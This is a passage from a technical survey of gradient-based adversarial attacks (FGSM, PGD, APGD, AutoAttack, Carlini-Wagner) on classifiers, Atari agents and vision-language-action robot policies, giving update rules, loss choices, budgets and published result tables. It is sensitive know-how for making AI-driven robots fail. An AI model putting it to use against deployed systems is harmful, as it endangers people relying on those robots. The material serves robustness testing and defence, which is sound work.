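The input gradient now plays the part of w. The untargeted attack raises the loss for a reference output y, so it steps in the direction of the gradient's signs:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

The earlier shift of 0.01 in the toy vehicle's two light sensors was an FGSM step. Such a step can push some values outside the valid range, for example by making a pixel brighter than white. *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (Papernot, Faghri and colleagues, 2016) describes an option in CleverHans, an open-source library of attacks, to clip these values to that range.

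For a targeted attack, the sign flips, because the attacker now wants to lower the loss for a chosen output. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, give this version:

x_adv = x − ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y_target))

The stop-or-go robot has only two options, so a step away from "go" and a step towards "stop" produce the same perturbation. With more options, the two perturbations usually differ.

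Using the true label as y in the untargeted version can also make a test misleading. When Kurakin and colleagues trained an image classifier on FGSM images made with the true labels, it became more accurate on such images than on clean ones. They concluded that the simple, predictable perturbation revealed the label, and recommended using the label the model predicts instead.

For a policy with continuous actions, FGSM fails if the loss is the squared error against the policy's own output. The toy vehicle outputs 0.8, so the loss is (a − 0.8)². At the clean input this is zero, its lowest possible value, so the gradient is also zero and FGSM changes nothing. Computing the gradient at a slightly noisy copy of the input fixes this. Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning in Robotics via Adaptive Gradient-Masked Adversarial Attacks*, add such noise in their attack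 on a walking robot.

### The ℓ2 and ℓ1 versions

In a linear model, the best step under an ℓ2 limit follows the gradient, so inputs with larger gradients change more. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. Under an ℓ1 limit, the best step changes the inputs with the largest gradients first, pushing each to the end of its range before changing the next.

Huang and colleagues set the three budgets for an input with d values and gradient g as follows:

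- ℓ∞: δ = ε · sign(g)
- ℓ2: δ = ε√d · g / ‖g‖₂
- ℓ1: the largest possible changes to the inputs with the largest |gᵢ|, up to a total of εd

Applied to the stop-or-go robot with ε = 0.125, and with the signs set to lower the margin, they give:

| Norm | Budget | New readings | New margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 0.125 | (0.375, 0.625, 0.375, 0.625) | 0 |
| ℓ2 | 0.25 | (0.287, 0.607, 0.447, 0.553) | −0.09 |
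| ℓ1 | 0.5 | (0, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | −0.5 |

The factors √d and d set each budget to the size of a perturbation that changes every value by ε. This favours the ℓ1 attack, because any perturbation that fits the ℓ∞ budget also fits the ℓ2 budget, and any that fits the ℓ2 budget also fits the ℓ1 budget. In a linear model, the ℓ1 attack therefore does at least as well as the other two for the same ε.

### The first attacks on trained policies

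In 2017, Huang and colleagues were the first to use adversarial examples against trained reinforcement-learning agents as they acted. For each of four Atari games (Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders), they trained agents with three algorithms. DQN (deep Q-network) trains a network to estimate each action's Q-value, the future reward the agent can expect if it takes that action and plays optimally afterwards. TRPO (trust region policy optimization) and A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic) train a network to output a probability for each action. All the agents had the same network design and took the 28,224 pixel values described earlier as input.

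For each game and algorithm, the team trained five policies from different random starting weights. They kept up to three policies that scored within 80% of the best over the last ten training iterations. Some combinations, such as Seaquest with A3C, had only one policy that met this threshold. Each result is the average total reward over ten rollouts.

The frames have no labels for the right move, so the attack treats the agent's preferred action as correct and raises its cross-entropy. This works directly for TRPO and A3C, but for DQN it gives a gradient of zero on almost every input. A DQN agent always plays the action with the highest Q-value, which amounts to giving that action a probability of 1. A tiny change to the pixels alters the Q-values slightly but almost never changes which one is highest. The loss therefore stays the same, and since the sign of a zero gradient is zero, FGSM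 returns the original frames.

Huang and colleagues avoided this problem with a softmax, which turns the Q-values into probabilities proportional to e^Q. Suppose the Q-values are 2.0, 1.5 and 1.0. The softmax gives the top action a probability of 0.51, and the loss is 0.68. If a change in the pixels raises the second Q-value to 1.6, the agent still plays the same action, but the loss rises to 0.71. The gradient therefore shows which pixels can bring the other Q-values closer to the highest one. Huang and colleagues used the softmax only to compute the perturbations, and during play the agent still chose the action with the highest Q-value.

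The attack lowered scores in every game and for every algorithm. In many cases an ℓ∞ budget of 0.001 cut the score by half or more. DQN agents were the most vulnerable, particularly to ℓ∞ perturbations on Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders.

For the same ε, the ℓ1 attack did the most damage, which is unsurprising given how the team set the budgets. At ε = 0.001, the ℓ1 budget is 28.2, enough to turn 28 pixels from black to white. In one Pong example, the ℓ1 attack drew a fake ball below the real one, and the agent missed the real ball.

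A change of 0.001 is about a quarter of one brightness step in an 8-bit image (1/255, or roughly 0.004), so an ordinary 8-bit camera, image file or video feed would round it away. The experiment shows how sensitive these policies are, but to use a perturbation this small, an attacker would have to change the numbers inside the agent's software, just before they reach the network.

### Are networks really that linear?

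Goodfellow and colleagues also took the success of such a crude attack as evidence that adversarial examples exist because deep networks are too linear. Others had blamed the networks' extreme nonlinearity. Designers choose components such as the ReLU, which passes positive values through unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, because nearly linear networks are easier to train. In such networks, small changes to many inputs can add up, as they do in w·x.

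Their experiments used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. For a logistic regression that separates 3s from 7s, FGSM finds the worst possible perturbation exactly, and with ε = 0.25 it raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. On all ten digits, the same ε gave an error rate of 99.9% for a shallow linear classifier and 89.4% for a deeper maxout network. This ε is about 32 times the 2/255 in the image example above, but people can still read the digits because they are almost entirely black and white.

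Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, tested the linear explanation. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions and is exactly linear within each one. They developed a way to calculate every point at which a straight line crosses from one region into another, and applied it to the line between an image and its FGSM version. The line crossed many regions, whereas the linear explanation in its strictest form predicts that both images lie in the same one. For normally trained networks, the line crossed a median of 1.36 times as many regions per unit of length as a line in a random direction. The ratio varied between images and was 0.99 at the 25th percentile.

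Crossing many regions would not matter if the gradient were nearly the same in all of them. Sotoudeh and Thakur therefore compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients along the line, and found an average error of more than 250%. They also found that networks trained to resist attacks had up to five times fewer regions along these lines, which makes them more linear there. If excess linearity caused the weakness, these networks would be expected to be less linear.

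These findings refute the strict linear explanation, but FGSM can still work. The loss rises by the dot product of δ and the *average* gradient along the line, so the attack succeeds as long as that average points broadly the same way as the first gradient. Large errors in individual regions can cancel out. Goodfellow and colleagues wrote that the perturbation only needs a positive dot product with the gradient, provided that ε is large enough. If the loss is strongly curved, however, the average can point in a different direction, and one step can miss perturbations that several smaller steps would find.

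### FGSM as a baseline on robots

Recent robot studies mostly run FGSM for comparison with stronger attacks. Zhang and colleagues made this comparison on a simulated four-legged robot called ANYmal. Its policy takes 34 state values, including body height, joint angles and velocities, and controls 12 joints. Every attack had a budget of 0.125 and ran for ten episodes of up to four seconds on each type of ground. PGD, covered in the next section, repeats the gradient step many times. The table shows the average reward, with the number of falls in brackets.

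| Attack | Flat ground | Hills | Obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.975 (0) | 0.920 (0) | 0.881 (0) |
| Random noise | 0.967 (0) | 0.903 (1) | 0.872 (0) |
| FGSM | 0.932 (0) | 0.811 (2) | 0.820 (0) |
| Random step, then FGSM | 0.833 (2) | 0.815 (2) | 0.811 (0) |
| PGD | 0.831 (3) | 0.827 (2) | 0.744 (1) |

On flat ground, FGSM reduced the robot's reward by about 4% and never made it fall. PGD with the same perturbation budget made it fall in three of ten episodes, which a tester using only FGSM would have missed. On hills, one step did about as much harm as many steps. Ten episodes are too few to draw much from a difference of one fall.

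*Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword* (Trinh, Akhtar and Azam, 2026) tests FGSM on two VLA models in LIBERO. OpenVLA-OFT is a version of OpenVLA that outputs continuous actions, and DeepThinkVLA writes a short plan in words before it acts. Each entry in the table is the share of tasks completed, averaged over 600 rollouts.

| Attack | Budget | OpenVLA-OFT | DeepThinkVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 96.5% | 93.0% |
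| FGSM | 2/255 | 96.2% | 86.2% |
| FGSM | 4/255 | 83.8% | 75.0% |
| FGSM | 8/255 | 83.5% | 55.8% |
| FGSM | 32/255 | 78.8% | 25.8% |
| PGD, ten steps | 4/255 | 35.2% | 75.5% |
| PGD, ten steps | 8/255 | 18.2% | 49.8% |

Under FGSM, OpenVLA-OFT looks more robust than DeepThinkVLA at every budget, but ten-step PGD reverses the ranking. Even a much larger budget doesn't make FGSM as effective as PGD against OpenVLA-OFT, which completed 78.8% of its tasks under FGSM at 32/255 but only 35.2% under PGD at 4/255. Against DeepThinkVLA at 4/255, PGD was no more effective than FGSM. Testers can't apply a standard correction to FGSM results, because the amount by which they understate a policy's weakness depends on the policy.

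Trinh and colleagues attribute the gap on OpenVLA-OFT to curvature in the part of the network that produces the actions. The FGSM figure of 83.5% is uncertain because results varied widely across the three repetitions on the LIBERO-Long tasks, but that variation is far too small to explain the gap. The paper also reports that a third model, RD-VLA, completed 65.2% of its tasks under FGSM at 8/255. Those perturbations came from DeepThinkVLA's gradients, so the figure measures transfer. When the team ran PGD with RD-VLA's own gradients, RD-VLA completed none of its tasks.

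Their tests in another simulator, SimplerEnv, show that a higher loss doesn't always mean worse behaviour. FGSM at 8/255 lowered the original OpenVLA's success rate by 35 percentage points on opening a drawer, but raised it by 6.7 points on moving one object near another. PGD lowered it on the same two tasks by 45 and 20 points respectively. On a third task, picking up a Coke can, the model succeeded only 10% of the time without any attack. FGSM raised this by 28 points and PGD by 33, apparently because the perturbations disrupted whatever the model was already doing wrong.

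### What success and failure can establish

FGSM is a good first check. If it makes a reliable policy fail and random noise of the same size does not, the policy is vulnerable at that budget, and no stronger attack is needed to prove it. In tests by Trinh and colleagues, FGSM was also faster than ten-step PGD, with rollouts taking about 2.5 times as long as clean ones rather than about ten times. If FGSM does no more harm than random noise, the test itself may be faulty, and the tester should first look for a zero gradient or an error in the code.

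FGSM's speed also makes it useful for training on adversarial examples, which requires generating new ones throughout. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) compared FGSM with PGD for fine-tuning vision transformers, a common type of image network. FGSM was a good, fast substitute at small budgets, where its perturbations were similar to PGD's, but at larger budgets its perturbations became weaker and less similar to PGD's.

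If FGSM fails, the tester has learned only that one perturbation within the budget is harmless. The failure may also be due to a faulty implementation. Papernot and colleagues warn that a good benchmark result can come from either a robust model or a weak version of the attack.

A network can even learn to defeat FGSM without becoming robust. Kurakin and colleagues trained an ImageNet classifier on one-step adversarial examples. Under a one-step attack that could change each colour value by up to 16 on a scale of 0 to 255, it was right 73.9% of the time, compared with 29.5% for a normally trained network. A many-step attack with the same limit reduced the adversarially trained network's accuracy to 1.5%.

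Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) explained why in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*. Training on one-step examples rewards a network for low loss at the single point the attack reaches. The network can achieve this by becoming robust, or by making its loss so sharply curved around each image that the gradient points in a useless direction. The second outcome is a form of gradient masking, in which adversarial inputs still exist but the gradients don't help an attack find them.

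The classifier that Kurakin and colleagues trained had learned to mask its gradient. One-step perturbations computed from its own gradient gave an error rate of 26.6%, but those computed from a different, undefended network gave 36.3%. A white-box attack should cause more errors than one that relies on another network's gradient, so this reversal is a warning sign of gradient masking.

Tramèr and colleagues also found a simple way around the problem, which is to take a small random step away from the image before computing the gradient. This one-step attack was stronger than FGSM for the same total budget, even against networks that had never trained on adversarial examples. Zhang and colleagues' walking robot had no such training either, and on flat ground the random step raised its falls from zero to two in ten episodes.

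## Repeated gradient steps: PGD and its self-adjusting form, APGD

FGSM computes one gradient and moves the full distance in a single step. Projected gradient descent (PGD) covers that distance in smaller steps and computes a new gradient after each one. It became the standard test of image classifiers after *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) argued that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. Most white-box studies of robots now use PGD or an attack built on it. PGD's results depend on the step size, which the tester has to choose. APGD is a version of PGD that adjusts the step size automatically.

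### The PGD update

For an untargeted attack with an ℓ∞ budget, each step is

xₖ₊₁ = Π(xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, xₖ, y)))

Here xₖ is the input after k steps and α is the step size. The attack computes the gradient at xₖ, not at the original input x. A targeted attack subtracts the step instead of adding it.

The projection Π returns the nearest allowed input. Under an ℓ∞ budget, it clips each value to within ε of its original value, and then to the valid range. Suppose a pixel starts at 0.50, with ε = 0.02 and α = 0.008. Three upward steps take it to 0.508, 0.516 and 0.524, and the projection cuts the last value to 0.52. Under an ℓ2 budget, the attack steps along the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length. If the perturbation δ becomes longer than ε, the projection multiplies it by ε/‖δ‖₂.

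With one step of size ε from the original input, PGD is the same as FGSM. More steps help when the loss curves. Take a policy with a single input, whose loss is sin(10δ), and a budget of 0.3. At δ = 0 the slope is positive, so FGSM moves to 0.3. But the loss peaks at about 0.157 and then falls, so FGSM ends with a loss of only 0.14. PGD with a step of 0.05 does much better:

| Step | δ | Loss | Direction of the next step |
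|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | up |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.479 | up |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.841 | up |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.997 | up |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.909 | down |
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.997 | up |

From here PGD alternates between 0.15 and 0.20 for as long as it runs. The basic algorithm returns its last point, so a ten-step attack ends at 0.20 with a loss of 0.909, even though an earlier point had a higher loss. A step size of 0.01 would get closer to the peak, but that takes 16 steps, and after ten it has only reached 0.10.

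### Random starts and restarts

PGD often starts from a random point within the budget. This avoids the zero gradient that some losses have at the clean input, and different starting points can lead to different local maxima of the loss.

A random start can also lead PGD to a poor result. In the sine example, the loss has a low point at −0.157. The slope is negative to the left of it, so any run that starts on that side moves to −0.3 and stays there, with a loss of −0.14. About 24% of random starts end this way. To deal with this, the tester uses restarts, running PGD from several random points and keeping the best result. The chance that five independent runs all get stuck is below one in a thousand.

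Mądry and colleagues found that PGD reached similar losses from different random starting points, although a model with many inputs, such as a real policy with hundreds of thousands, might be expected to have a few perturbations far better than the rest. They tested classifiers of MNIST digits and of CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. For each of several test images, they started PGD from 100,000 random points and ran it until the loss stopped rising. The final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers, even though the perturbations were about as far apart as random points within the budget.

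They therefore conjectured that an attack that uses only gradients of the loss with respect to the input will not find much higher maxima than PGD does. If so, a network that withstands PGD should also withstand other gradient-based attacks. They noted that isolated, much higher maxima might still exist, but they had not found any in 100,000 restarts.

Similar losses do not guarantee similar results, since a small difference can decide whether an input crosses a decision boundary. The same paper shows this for an MNIST network trained on PGD examples, with ε = 0.3:

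| Attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| FGSM | 95.6% |
| PGD, 40 steps, one run | 93.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps, one run | 91.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 20 restarts | 90.4% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 restarts | 89.3% |

A tester who stopped at 40 steps and one run would have counted 6.8% of the digits as errors instead of 10.7%.

### How APGD sets its own step

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) identifies three weaknesses in PGD. Its step size is fixed, and the result depends heavily on the size chosen. It ignores how many iterations are available. It continues in the same way whether or not the loss is rising. Auto-PGD (APGD) changes the step size during the run, and the tester chooses only the number of iterations.

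APGD starts with a step η of 2ε, enough to cross the whole allowed range. Each update computes an ordinary PGD step and mixes it with the previous movement:

z = Π(xₖ + η · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, xₖ, y)))

xₖ₊₁ = Π(xₖ + 0.75 · (z − xₖ) + 0.25 · (xₖ − xₖ₋₁))

The last term is momentum, which smooths out the very large early steps. APGD also keeps a record of the best point so far.

At set checkpoints, it halves the step if either of these conditions holds:

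1. Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
2. The step size did not change at the last checkpoint, and the best loss has not improved since.

After halving the step size, APGD restarts from the best point found so far. Large early steps explore the allowed region, and smaller later steps refine the best candidate. The first checkpoint comes after 22% of the iterations. Each later interval is three percentage points shorter than the last, down to a minimum of 6%. For 100 iterations, the checkpoints fall at 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99.

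In the sine example the budget is 0.3, so APGD starts with a step of 0.6. From δ = 0, the first three updates lead to 0.3, −0.075 and 0.1125. The third has a loss of 0.902, the highest so far. But the step is far too large for this loss function, and the search settles into a cycle close to 0.3, −0.1 and 0.1. By iteration 22, only eight steps have raised the loss, and the first condition requires at least 16.5, so APGD halves the step to 0.3 and returns to 0.1125. Three updates later it is at 0.176, with a loss of 0.983.

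The following checkpoints each halve the step again. Just after the fifth halving, at iteration 82, δ is 0.155 and the loss is 0.9998. APGD needed more than 70 iterations to beat the result PGD reached in three, but only because PGD's step of 0.05 happened to suit this loss. A tester does not know the right step for an unfamiliar policy in advance.

### A loss that ignores the scale of the logits

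Croce and Hein also found a fault in the cross-entropy loss. If zᵢ is the logit of option i and pᵢ its probability, the gradient for the correct option y is

∇ₓCE = (p_y − 1) ∇ₓz_y + Σ pᵢ ∇ₓzᵢ

where the sum covers the other options. When the network is almost certain, p_y is close to 1 and every other pᵢ is close to 0, so the whole gradient nearly vanishes. Ordinary computer arithmetic may then round it to exactly zero, which leaves PGD without a direction.

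A network can cause this without being any more robust. Suppose three options have logits 2.0, 1.5 and 1.0, and the first is correct. If a developer multiplies all the logits by 1,000, the network still makes the same choice for every input, but the second option's probability falls to about e⁻⁵⁰⁰, which single-precision arithmetic stores as zero. Croce and Hein demonstrated the effect on a published CIFAR-10 classifier. PGD was ineffective against it because almost every entry of the gradient was zero, and dividing the logits by a constant made the attack work.

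One remedy is the loss from the Carlini-Wagner attack, max zᵢ − z_y, where the maximum covers the wrong options. It is positive exactly when the network chooses wrongly, and it does not fade as the network becomes certain. It still grows and shrinks with the logits. Croce and Hein divided it by another difference between logits, so that the scale cancels out. The result is the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

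DLR = −(z_y − max zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

The numbers in brackets rank the logits from highest to lowest. In the example, DLR is −(2.0 − 1.5)/(2.0 − 1.0) = −0.5. Multiplying every logit by 1,000 gives −500/1,000, which is still −0.5. Adding a constant to every logit also leaves DLR unchanged, because both differences stay the same. DLR lies between −1 and 0 when the network classifies an input correctly, and it becomes positive when a wrong option has the highest logit.

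To steer the network towards a chosen option t, one could replace max zᵢ with z_t. But if t happened to rank third, the numerator and denominator would be equal, and the loss would stay at −1 with no gradient. The targeted version therefore uses the average of the third and fourth logits in the denominator:

Targeted DLR = −(z_y − z_t) / (z₍₁₎ − (z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎)/2)

With logits of 2.0, 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5 and the third option as the target, this gives −1.0/1.25 = −0.8, and the value can now change as the attack proceeds.

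### APGD and AutoAttack on image classifiers

Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD on 43 classifiers designed to resist ℓ∞ attacks. The six versions used three step sizes (ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε), each with and without momentum. Every attack had 100 iterations and five restarts. In the table, robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier still labels correctly under attack, so a lower figure means a stronger attack.

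| Loss | Models on which APGD beat all six versions | Average robust accuracy, PGD with momentum and step ε/4 | Average robust accuracy, APGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 32 of 43 | 54.84% | 54.00% |
| Carlini-Wagner loss | 37 of 43 | 50.42% | 49.46% |
| DLR | 35 of 43 | 50.47% | 48.53% |

The version of PGD that most often did best used momentum and a step of ε/4. APGD's automatic step beat it by only one or two percentage points on average, while changing APGD's loss from cross-entropy to DLR gained 5.5 points. The automatic step is more useful than its average gain suggests, because the best fixed step differed from model to model, and a tester who tries only one may choose badly. APGD lost mainly on models where the extreme step of 2ε worked best. Croce and Hein think these models' defences make the gradient misleading, so a search with huge, almost random jumps does better.

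They then built AutoAttack, which runs four attacks on each image and counts a success if any of them works:

- APGD with cross-entropy, for 100 iterations.
- APGD with targeted DLR, for 100 iterations towards each of the nine likeliest wrong classes.
- FAB, a white-box attack that looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the class, also with nine targets.
- Square Attack, a black-box random search with 5,000 queries and no gradients.

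Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack with the same settings on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. For 48 of the 49 deterministic classifiers, it found a lower robust accuracy than the developers had reported, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 of them and more than 30 points for eight. For the remaining one, AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of the published figure, which the developers had obtained with an attack that required far more computation. In all nine tests of classifiers with random components, AutoAttack found a lower accuracy than reported, by more than 10 points in seven.

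Four of the classifiers show why a single attack is not enough. All the figures are robust accuracies in per cent:

| Classifier | Reported | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, trained on PGD examples by Mądry and colleagues | 47.04 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 |
| MNIST, trained on PGD examples by Mądry and colleagues | 89.62 | 90.57 | 90.57 | 93.69 | 88.56 | 88.50 |
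| CIFAR-10, trained with a substitute for cross-entropy | 31.4 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 |
| CIFAR-10, with a discontinuous activation function | 52.4 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |

Results on the first network fit the conjecture of Mądry and colleagues well, as three different gradient attacks agree to within half a percentage point. On the third, the same search rule left 89.48% accuracy with one loss and 0% with another, so the conjecture cannot hold across losses. On the fourth, gradient masking misdirects every attack that follows gradients, and random search does best. Across the deterministic models, targeted DLR was never more than 12 points behind the best attack, while cross-entropy was up to 89 points behind.

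AutoAttack is still the usual robustness test for image classifiers. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) relies on RobustBench, a public benchmark whose main measure is accuracy under AutoAttack. Accuracy can be much lower under AutoAttack than under plain PGD. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that one CIFAR-10 classifier, attacked with a budget of 8/255, had an accuracy of 51.31% under 50-step PGD and 42.43% under AutoAttack.

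A very strong attack can be a poor tool for comparing weak models. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) uses FGSM and PGD for its main comparison of image classifiers because AutoAttack pushed nearly all the undefended ones below 10% accuracy. Most robot policies are undefended too, so a tester who wants to rank them may need a smaller perturbation budget as well as a stronger attack.

### What carries over to robot policies

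APGD's step rule works for any policy that gives a usable gradient, because it needs only a loss to increase and a budget to stay within. The DLR loss needs at least three options, and its targeted form needs four, so neither works on the stop-or-go robot in the FGSM section, which has only two. DLR also needs logits, which a policy that outputs joint torques or a flow-generated action chunk doesn't have. For such policies, the tester can use the step rule with another loss, such as the squared distance between the policy's action and a reference action. If the reference is the policy's own clean action, the search needs a random start, as FGSM does.

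DLR suits game-playing agents with a handful of moves. Their Q-values grow with the size of the rewards, and large Q-values can shrink the cross-entropy gradient towards zero, as large logits can. PGD attacks on these agents still commonly apply cross-entropy to the Q-values. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020) describes this set-up, with a step of ε/K for K iterations. A pixel then changes by the full ε only if its gradient has the same sign at every iteration.

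OpenVLA has 256 bins per action value, which is enough for both the targeted and untargeted forms of DLR. But untargeted DLR, like cross-entropy, rewards a shift to the next bin, which barely moves the arm. A tester can instead aim targeted DLR at a distant bin, or combine APGD's step rule with a loss that measures movement, such as UADA.

APGD also compares loss values from one iteration to the next. If a diffusion or flow policy draws fresh noise each time, the loss may rise or fall by chance and cause APGD to halve its step size unnecessarily. For classifiers with random components, Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients at each point. With a flow policy, the tester can also hold the starting noise fixed during the search.

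### When more steps do not do more harm

Attacks on robots usually run PGD from scratch on each new observation. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Learned Telesurgery Policies* (2026) describes this procedure for surgical robots. At each time step, the attacker takes the current clean observation, runs K iterations and passes only the final perturbation to the policy. The loss compares the policy's action on the clean observation with its action on the perturbed one.

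Researchers have chosen very different iteration counts and step sizes for these attacks. *Diffusion Policy Attacker* (2024) uses 50 iterations with a budget of 0.03 and a step size one-sixteenth of the budget. For each decision, it jointly perturbs four images, from two camera views at two moments. ADVLA, the attack in *Attention-Guided Patch-Wise Sparse Adversarial Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), uses six iterations with a budget of 4/255 and a step size one-quarter of the budget. Some of the difference in reported failure rates may come from these settings and not from the policies.

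More iterations usually bring a higher loss, but they do not always make the agent behave worse, because the loss for one frame is an imperfect stand-in for the score of a whole game. *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) compares FGSM with ten-step PGD on Atari agents, using three standard losses. In Qbert, the agent averaged 13,564 without an attack. FGSM cut this to between 156 and 193, depending on the loss, and PGD only to between 341 and 437. In Space Invaders, PGD did slightly more harm than FGSM with two of the losses and less with the third. Either attack ruined the agent's play in both games, so these differences matter little in practice.

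The same problem appears in robot navigation. *Rethinking Adversarial Attacks in Reinforcement Learning from Policy Distribution Perspective* (2025) tests attacks on three navigation tasks in Safety Gymnasium, a collection of simulated environments. On all three, 50-step PGD reduced the reward of undefended policies by less than FGSM did. These policies are stochastic, meaning they output a probability distribution over actions and draw each action from it. The paper argues that a loss based on individual actions misses much of an attack's effect on this distribution.

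Its alternative, distribution-aware PGD (DAPGD), keeps the PGD update but increases the Bhattacharyya distance between the policy's clean and attacked action distributions. For distributions p and q, this distance is −ln ∫√(p·q), which is zero when they are identical and grows as they overlap less. For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ and means that differ by Δ, it equals Δ²/(8σ²). If the attack shifts the average steering command by 0.1, the distance is 0.005 when σ is 0.5 and 0.5 when σ is 0.05. The same shift therefore produces a distance a hundred times larger when the policy concentrates its probability on a narrower range of commands.

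DAPGD reduced the reward by 22.03% more than the best of seven other attacks, averaged over the three tasks. Despite its name, it is not a form of APGD, and APGD was not among the seven. The comparison is evidence that a better loss strengthens the attack, but it does not show how much a better step rule would add.

### The π0.5 policy at three budgets

In *Breaking Flow-Matching Embodied Policies with Trajectory-Coupled Adversarial Perturbations*, Pan, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested two losses on π0.5 in LIBERO with the same form of PGD. The policy turned noise into an action chunk in five flow steps, and the robot executed five actions before the policy received a new image. At each new image, the attack ran 40 iterations with momentum and no restarts.

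The simpler loss, which they call Visual-PGD, measures how far the five actions about to be executed move from their clean values. Their own attack, TPCA, adds a term for the flow steps that produce those actions. The main parts of its loss are

Σ ωₕ‖a′ₕ − aₕ‖₂ + w · ⅕ Σ ‖v′ₖ − vₖ‖₂

where aₕ is the h-th executed action, vₖ is the direction that the network predicts at flow step k, and the primes mark values under attack. The weights ωₕ add up to 1. The weight w rises from 0.24 towards 0.60 as the actions move further, so that the attack does not spend its budget on changing the flow before it has changed the actions. Both attacks also share a few smaller terms, and Visual-PGD simply sets w to zero.

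The main test used one LIBERO task, which the policy completed almost every time without an attack. The drop is how far task success fell in percentage points, and the action shift is the average distance between the policy's actions with and without the attack, in the policy's own units.

| Budget | Drop, Visual-PGD | Drop, TPCA | Action shift, Visual-PGD | Action shift, TPCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
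| 3/255 | 98 | 98 | 1.41 | 1.91 |
| 2/255 | 87 | 91 | 0.94 | 1.43 |
| 1/255 | 17 | 38 | 0.21 | 0.48 |

Random noise of the same size caused no drop at 3/255. Both attacks make nearly every rollout fail at that budget, so their strength can be compared by action shift but not by task success. At 1/255, the flow term more than doubles the drop. Pan and colleagues suggest that comparing the flow at every step gives the search more information to use when the budget is small. The number of iterations matters at least as much. In earlier trials with only three iterations, the drop was about 7 points even with the flow term and a larger budget.

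The results varied widely between tasks. On two other LIBERO tasks, with a budget of 2/255, TPCA caused drops of 35 and 47 points and Visual-PGD caused drops of 22 and 43. At 1/255, neither attack caused a drop of more than 5 points on these tasks, although TPCA still moved the actions 71% to 94% further than Visual-PGD did.

Each row of the table uses only eight or nine random seeds, after Pan and colleagues excluded those on which the policy succeeded less than 80% of the time without an attack. They tested the action shift for statistical significance, but not the drop. They report three trials per seed, but the drops they plot for individual seeds are multiples of one fifth, which three trials cannot produce.

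The step size also complicates the comparison between budgets. It was 0.007 throughout, about 0.6 times the budget at 3/255 but 1.8 times the budget at 1/255. A step larger than the budget makes it hard to settle on a good perturbation, so the drops of 17 and 38 points may understate how fragile the policy is at 1/255. APGD would start with an even larger step at 1/255 but would halve it whenever progress stalled.

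### Why robot tests rarely use APGD

Literature searches in December 2026 found no study that runs APGD or AutoAttack on the policy of a robot or simulated agent. An appendix or code repository may contain such an experiment, but they are clearly rare in this field. Even the paper cited for APGD in Xing and colleagues' survey is about large multimodal models, which answer questions about images. Pan and colleagues discuss AutoAttack as a step towards more reliable testing but do not run it.

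Robot researchers have mostly stayed with PGD. FreezeVLA and ANNIE, both in the survey by Li and colleagues, are built on it. *Deep-Attack over the Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses FGSM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner. It repeats the view that PGD is the strongest first-order attack, although Croce and Hein had shown in 2020 that PGD can fail badly. *Capability and Robustness Cannot Both Be Free* (2026) applies PGD to OpenVLA at budgets from 2/255 to 16/255, on 200 recorded frames per setting.

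AutoAttack has two practical drawbacks for robots: three of its four parts depend on classes, and it is slow in a closed loop. Its white-box parts need 1,900 iterations per image if none succeeds early. ADVLA takes about 0.06 seconds per iteration on a VLA. At that speed, one image would take nearly two minutes, and a rollout with 200 new images would take more than six hours. These times exclude Square Attack's 5,000 queries per image.

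These objections apply to PGD as well as APGD. Each APGD iteration requires one forward and one backward pass, the same as PGD, and the tester can run APGD for the same number of iterations.

The closest evidence comes from multimodal models that share their basic design with VLAs. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) uses APGD to attack versions of LLaVA, an open model that answers questions about images, with several vision encoders. The least robust encoder limited the robustness of the whole model. OpenVLA also combines vision encoders, SigLIP and DINOv2, so its weaker encoder could limit its robustness in the same way. Nobody appears to have tested this with APGD on a robot task.

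## Finding the smallest change that works: the Carlini-Wagner attack

The Carlini-Wagner attack searches for the smallest perturbation that produces a chosen output, whereas FGSM, PGD and APGD search for the most harmful perturbation within a fixed budget, ε. For each input, the tester gets the size of the perturbation it found, rather than only whether an attack succeeded at one value of ε.

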